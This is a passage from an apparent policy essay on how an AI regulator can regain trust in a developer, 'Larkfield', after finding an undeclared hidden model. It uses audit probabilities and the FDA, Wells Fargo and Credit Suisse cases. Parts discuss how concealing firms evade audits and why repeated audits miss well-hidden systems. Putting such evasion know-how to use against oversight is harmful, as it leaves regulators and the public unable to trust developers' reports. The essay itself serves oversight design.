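A developer can respond by letting fewer people know about the hidden model. Cartels already do something like this. Jensen and colleagues cite examples of members who used private email accounts and unregistered phones, met abroad, and kept secretaries and administrative staff out of their arrangements. But a cartel needs only a few executives to agree on a price, while a developer gains less from a hidden model when fewer employees know about it. A coding agent, for example, is not much use to the developer if most of its engineers can't know it exists.

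Whistleblower protection can also harm honest firms. An employee may misunderstand a disputed rule and report a model that the developer had no duty to declare, or pass on details that a competitor or foreign government would want. A confidential channel to the regulator reduces the risk of leaks but can't remove it.

There is also little evidence on how well formal reporting schemes work. Toffel and Short note that in 2004 government auditors found no formal national evaluation of the overall effectiveness of American aviation's safety reporting programme, which had run since 1975. The argument for protecting AI staff who report problems rests more on individual cases, such as those of Dinesh Thakur at Ranbaxy and Cashton Briscoe at Cetero, who both told the FDA about false data that its inspectors had not found.

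## Deciding when to rely on the firm again

A regulator can't rerun all of Larkfield's tests forever, and Larkfield has little reason to pay for better records if nobody will believe them. Both therefore need a way for the regulator to start relying on Larkfield again. Larkfield should know the conditions from the start so it can work towards them. The regulator can publish these conditions without revealing when it will visit or where it will look.

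A period without another discovery is evidence of honesty only if someone would probably have caught a dishonest firm in that time. This limits what a regulator can learn from a waiting period of, say, two years, which is the easiest condition to write. Suppose nobody audits Larkfield, and each year there is a 2% chance of a leak at a firm that is concealing things and no chance of one at a firm that isn't. The first audit left a 24% chance that Larkfield was concealing things. Ten years without a leak would lower that only to about 21%.

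### What a clean audit is worth

Audits do better because a concealing firm has a real chance of failing them. Suppose an audit catches a concealing firm half the time and flags other firms 10% of the time for honest mistakes or poor records. A concealing firm then passes 50% of audits and other firms pass 90%, so each clean result multiplies the odds of concealment by 5/9. The table shows the chance that Larkfield is concealing something after a run of clean audits, both for this audit and for a weaker one that catches a concealing firm a fifth of the time.

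| Clean audits in a row | Audit catches half of concealing firms | Audit catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% |
| 15 | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Three clean results from the better audit bring the figure back to 5%, where it stood before anyone found the ninth model. The weaker audit needs fifteen clean results, which would take seven and a half years at two audits a year, so a regulator gains more from improving an audit than from repeating it.

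A bad audit result changes the estimated chance of concealment much more than a clean one does. If the better audit flagged Larkfield on the fourth visit, that chance would rise from 5% to 21%, almost back to where it started.

Clean audits can even be slight evidence of concealment. In the earlier example of detection avoidance, the developer facing the larger fine cut its chance of discovery to 4%. If Larkfield could hide that well, a clean audit would raise the probability of concealment from 24% to 25%, because careless firms fail audits more often than expert concealers do.

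Even when the chance of concealment is back at 5%, Larkfield still looks more careless than it did before the discovery. If the audits didn't help distinguish candid firms from careless ones, the chance that a given claim is false would be about 10%, up from 6.6% before the discovery. Larkfield has to show both that it isn't hiding anything and that it has repaired its records.

### Why repeating the same audit adds little

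The table assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching a concealing firm. In practice, a system that escaped the first audit probably did so for a reason that may still apply at the second.

Suppose that half of concealing firms hide their systems where the audit finds them 90% of the time, and half hide them where it finds them 10% of the time. The audit still catches half of concealing firms on average. One clean result lowers the chance that Larkfield is concealing systems to 15%, as before, but three lower it only to 14%. Further audits hardly help after that, because nearly all the remaining concealing firms are in the well-hidden half, and they pass as often as honest firms. One audit of a different kind that could catch half of those firms would lower the chance to 8%.

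Something like this happened at Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that helped American customers hide money from the tax authorities. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's services company accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2025, describes a set of accounts worth over $27 million. In 2015 a banker altered the records to hide that the money came from an American. Three of the bank's units then reviewed the file. One took the banker's word for the change. Another asked about it and accepted the explanation from the desk that managed the account. The third let the account stay open on condition that the same banker would "perform heightened due diligence".

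Any of the three reviews could have uncovered the fraud by tracing the money to two closed accounts whose files named the American. But they all started from the altered file and the explanations of the people who managed it, so the three were worth little more than one. At Larkfield, the supervisor should change the inspectors and the evidence they start from each time, using cloud bills for one inspection and staff interviews for the next.

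### How the US drug regulator lifts its distrust

Under its Application Integrity Policy, the FDA stops reviewing a firm's applications until it can trust the data. Before the agency will consider lifting the policy, the firm must complete a credible internal review designed to find every wrongful act, using an outside consultant who is free to work independently. The firm must also write and carry out a corrective plan. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), a guide to the policy, adds that the agency should receive the consultant's reports at the same time as the firm, so the firm cannot soften them first.

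As part of the plan, the firm must identify everyone who was or may have been involved and remove them from authority over anything the FDA regulates. Possible involvement is enough, which is hard on an innocent manager, but the firm doesn't have to fire the manager.

The firm must also withdraw any questionable applications. To replace false data, it must file a new application that identifies what was false, and its most senior official must certify the new version. The FDA's field office must confirm in writing that the firm has done all this.

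The inspectors who check the firm's work are supposed to find "positive evidence" that its data are reliable, such as effective controls and documents that support each other. This partly solves the problem with clean audits, because a careless firm would struggle to produce records that agree.

The table shows how an AI regulator might adapt each condition.

| FDA condition | Version for an AI developer | Main obstacle |
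|---|---|---|
| Independent review | An outside search for undeclared systems, with reports going to the regulator and the firm together | The developer may limit access unless it has made a binding commitment |
| Corrective plan | An inventory that updates from computing bills and access logs | Cost, but the developer can start at once |
| Removal from authority | New people sign the inventory and test reports | No express power to remove managers |
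| Withdrawal of applications | The developer withdraws doubtful reports and files new ones | It can usually keep selling the model in the meantime |
| Confirmation by inspectors | The regulator's own staff check the repairs | Few inspectors in Europe, and no routine power under California's SB 53 |

The first two conditions carry over to AI most easily. The withdrawal condition is much weaker for AI. A developer needs no approval to release a model, so it could leave a doubtful report uncorrected for years without losing a sale. A regulator would have to apply pressure another way, such as through daily penalties.

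Bank regulators have more power over individuals than AI regulators do. The OCC (2025) announced enforcement actions against three former senior executives of Wells Fargo over the bank's sales practices. The actions came more than eight years after the first public penalties, too late to make the bank's reports more reliable in the meantime. Regulators can get changes faster when the bank agrees to them. When the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth, the bank agreed to replace four directors within the year (Federal Reserve, 2018).

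An AI regulator could ask for a similar undertaking. It could also refuse to rely on anything a particular manager has signed, which requires no special power. It should be careful about asking a developer to move researchers, though, since the people who built a hidden model may be the only ones who know how to run it safely. Removing them from reporting would usually be enough.

### Wells Fargo and the end of the growth cap

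Wells Fargo knew from the beginning what it had to do to grow again. The Federal Reserve's 2018 order required two independent reviews, by experts the Fed accepted and with a scope it approved in advance. The first covered the bank's improvements. The second was to test their "efficacy and sustainability" once they had become part of the bank's normal business. The bank needed only the first review to have the cap on its growth lifted, but needed both to have the order ended.

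The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* (2025) lifted the cap on 30 May 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), its staff had examined the outside assessments and had also assessed the bank's management and risk controls themselves. The rest of the 2018 order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the bank had completed both reviews and met all the conditions. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that the bank, once subject to more than a dozen regulatory orders, then had one public enforcement action left.

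Some members of Congress thought the Fed had lifted the cap too early. In a letter published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters listed three actions that other regulators had brought against Wells Fargo in the previous nine months, over its controls on money laundering, fraud on the payment service Zelle, and its handling of clients' cash. They also cited a report by a coalition of bank workers, in which 84% of the branch staff surveyed were worried about pressure from sales goals. According to that report, employees who handled internal complaints had been laid off or encouraged to downgrade allegations.

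The three actions don't show that the Fed was wrong. It had required better management and risk controls, not a spotless record, and the Zelle case was a lawsuit that also named two other large banks. The claim about complaints is more worrying, because a bank that downgrades complaints will look better to its supervisors as it gets worse. But the coalition belongs to a union that was organising the bank's staff, and its evidence comes partly from its own members.

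Warren and Waters have a stronger case when they object that the Fed explained its decision in a vague two-page order. In the order, the Fed states that the bank met the conditions but gives none of the evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the decision was right. Supervisors have good reasons to keep examination reports confidential, but the Fed could have published a summary of what its staff tested and found. An AI regulator that restores trust in a developer should publish such a summary, partly because other developers will want to know what was enough to restore it.

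In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) credited the result to focused managers, a strong board and strict supervision, and warned that all three "will need to continue".

### Credit Suisse and the second guilty plea

In May 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans file false tax returns. It had repeatedly told prosecutors that it had found its American customers' accounts. In October 2013 it passed on its consultants' view that the bank had identified all of these accounts "to a 95% confidence level with a 1% tolerable error rate".

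This claim of completeness could be no more reliable than the search behind it. According to the Department of Justice, the bank first looked for accounts that its computer system had flagged as American. It then searched more records, but not the notes in which bankers described their customers and where the money came from. Reviewers also looked at each account separately, and sometimes reached opposite conclusions about two accounts belonging to the same customer.

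After the plea, New York's financial regulator put an independent monitor in the bank. With the monitor's help, the bank began searching for accounts whose owners' names matched those of known or possible Americans. It reviewed about 33,000 accounts and found more than 500 that it had missed. By the time the monitor left in July 2018, the bank had closed most of its older American accounts.

Credit Suisse had not closed all of the accounts, and its bankers had meanwhile falsified records and processed fictitious donations to hide who owned the money. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) lists three ways the bank broke its 2014 promises. The bank was slow to close some accounts it knew were American, opened others without documenting them properly, and failed to report information about accounts it had closed.

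In May 2025 Credit Suisse Services, by then part of UBS, pleaded guilty to hiding more than $4 billion in at least 475 accounts. It was fined $217 million, the legal maximum and twice what it had earned from the accounts, with no discount for cooperating because it had broken the earlier agreement. Other payments, including a settlement over accounts in Singapore, brought the total to about $511 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Services AG Admits to Conspiring with U.S. Taxpayers*. UBS had come across the Singapore accounts in 2023 while merging the two banks' businesses there, and had reported them voluntarily. As a new owner that had taken no part in the original search, UBS was well placed to notice what that search had missed.

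The two cases differ in how the authorities checked the repairs. The Federal Reserve kept the cap on Wells Fargo until outsiders approved by the Fed, and then Fed staff, had examined the bank's work. In 2014 the prosecutors had mainly Credit Suisse's assurance that its search was complete, and the more thorough search came only after the plea. The comparison favours checking first, but two cases can't prove much, especially since the banks had different tasks. Wells Fargo had to repair its management, while Credit Suisse had to find accounts that some of its own bankers were hiding. The Wells Fargo result is also only about 18 months old, and problems could still emerge, since the failure at Credit Suisse took 11 years to reach a court.

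The 2025 agreement again describes the investigation of the Swiss accounts as "comprehensive and thorough", although the bank has not looked closely at every account that may be American. This time the prosecutors protected themselves better by requiring the bank to report new information within 30 days of discovering it, including anything inconsistent with what it said before. An AI regulator should put the same duty in any settlement over a hidden deployment, so that the developer has to correct its assurances if they prove wrong.

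### Signs that trust is returning too early

Delay in producing simple facts is one of the clearest warnings that a firm is not ready to be relied on again. In February 2020, the Justice Department asked Credit Suisse how many American accounts it had found since its plea. The bank arranged to present the figures in May 2021, then cancelled four days beforehand because it was not sure they were right. It took about three years to supply everything. The pandemic caused part of the delay, but a bank that can't count the accounts it has found can't reliably say it has found them all. If Larkfield needs months to list the models its staff used last week, its records are not yet repaired, whatever its corrective plan contains.

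A regulator should also worry if its evidence comes mostly from the firm. The Federal Reserve has recently moved somewhat toward relying on such evidence. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told its examiners to rely on a bank's internal audit to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem, if they rate the audit function satisfactory. Under the statement, examiners should close an enforcement action without waiting to see whether the repair lasts, then watch the bank and act again if the problem returns. They should also stop comparing several banks at once unless a senior official decides that the benefits exceed the costs.

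Industry groups praised the new principles, while the Fed's previous head of supervision criticized them, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025). The OCC has made a similar change. It will now end an enforcement action once a bank has met the essential requirements, even if minor ones remain, and it has deleted its guidance on banks with persistent weaknesses (OCC, 2026).

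There is a reasonable case for these changes. Repeating work that a competent audit team has already done wastes examiners' time, and a bank that stays under an order for years after fixing its problems learns that fixing them early brings no reward. Aiken and Williams also want examiners to describe each problem clearly enough for an ordinary person to know what fixing it would involve, which any firm trying to regain its regulator's trust would welcome.

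The approach works for defects that would be noticed if they returned. It works poorly for concealment, because a regulator that closes the case and waits for the problem to reappear may never see it. Internal auditors can miss what managers hide from them, and comparison between banks exposed many of India's bad loans. An AI regulator could borrow the clear language and the promise to finish on time, but it should verify a firm's inventory itself.

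The regulator should also be wary of relaxing its checks because it needs the inspectors elsewhere or because the developer's new model is popular. Neither is new evidence about the developer. It helps to write down what evidence has changed since the last decision. If none has, the regulator should wait.

### Restoring trust claim by claim

Some of Larkfield's claims are easier for a regulator to check than others, so the regulator could start relying on those long before the rest. The table shows one proposed order, which no AI regulator has tried.

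| Claim | Evidence the regulator needs first |
|---|---|
| Test result for a declared model | Its own rerun agrees, on the version staff actually use |
| "We test every model before staff use it" | Test dates come before first use in the logs, for a random sample of models over at least two quarters |
| Incident reports | They match evidence from outside the firm, and staff can report confidentially |
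| "This inventory is complete" | Several clean searches, each starting from different records |

The first row might take weeks and the last might take several years. Restoring trust in the easy claims early frees inspectors to work on the inventory and gives Larkfield some reward before the process ends. The regulator should keep making occasional checks at every stage. Similarly, in its model letter for lifting the policy, the FDA warns the firm to expect continued monitoring.

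The regulator could also look for positive evidence by planting a model. With one senior executive's permission, an inspector sets up a harmless model inside Larkfield without telling the staff who compile the inventory, then checks whether it appears on the next list. If it does, the inventory process works at least for models of that kind. The test can only detect careless omissions, because a firm that deliberately leaves out certain models would still list the planted one.

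The FDA's practice is an argument against restoring trust in stages. Under its manual, staff should lift the policy for all the affected applications or for none, except for drugs that patients urgently need. The manual does not explain this rule, but there are good reasons for it. A firm that recovers its most valuable applications first may lose interest in repairing the rest. Claims also depend on each other, since a test result is of little use if the regulator can't be sure the firm tested the model it uses. And a firm could dispute each claim separately, which would exhaust a small regulator.

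At Wells Fargo, the Fed removed the most expensive restriction first, and the bank still finished the remaining work within a year. This is only weak evidence against the worry that a firm will lose interest in finishing repairs once restrictions ease, because it is one case and the bank had been working on the repairs since 2018. A regulator can reduce the risk by granting last whatever the developer most wants, such as an end to unannounced inspections.

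The better approach probably depends on why the system was missing. If Larkfield misread a disputed rule or kept poor records, restoring trust claim by claim makes sense, because the regulator can confirm each repair separately. If senior managers concealed the ninth model, every claim that rests on their word is in doubt for the same reason, and the regulator should restore those claims together, after the managers have lost authority over reporting. In either case, if the regulator learns of another undeclared system, it should again stop relying on every claim that the same cause could have affected, including those it has already restored.
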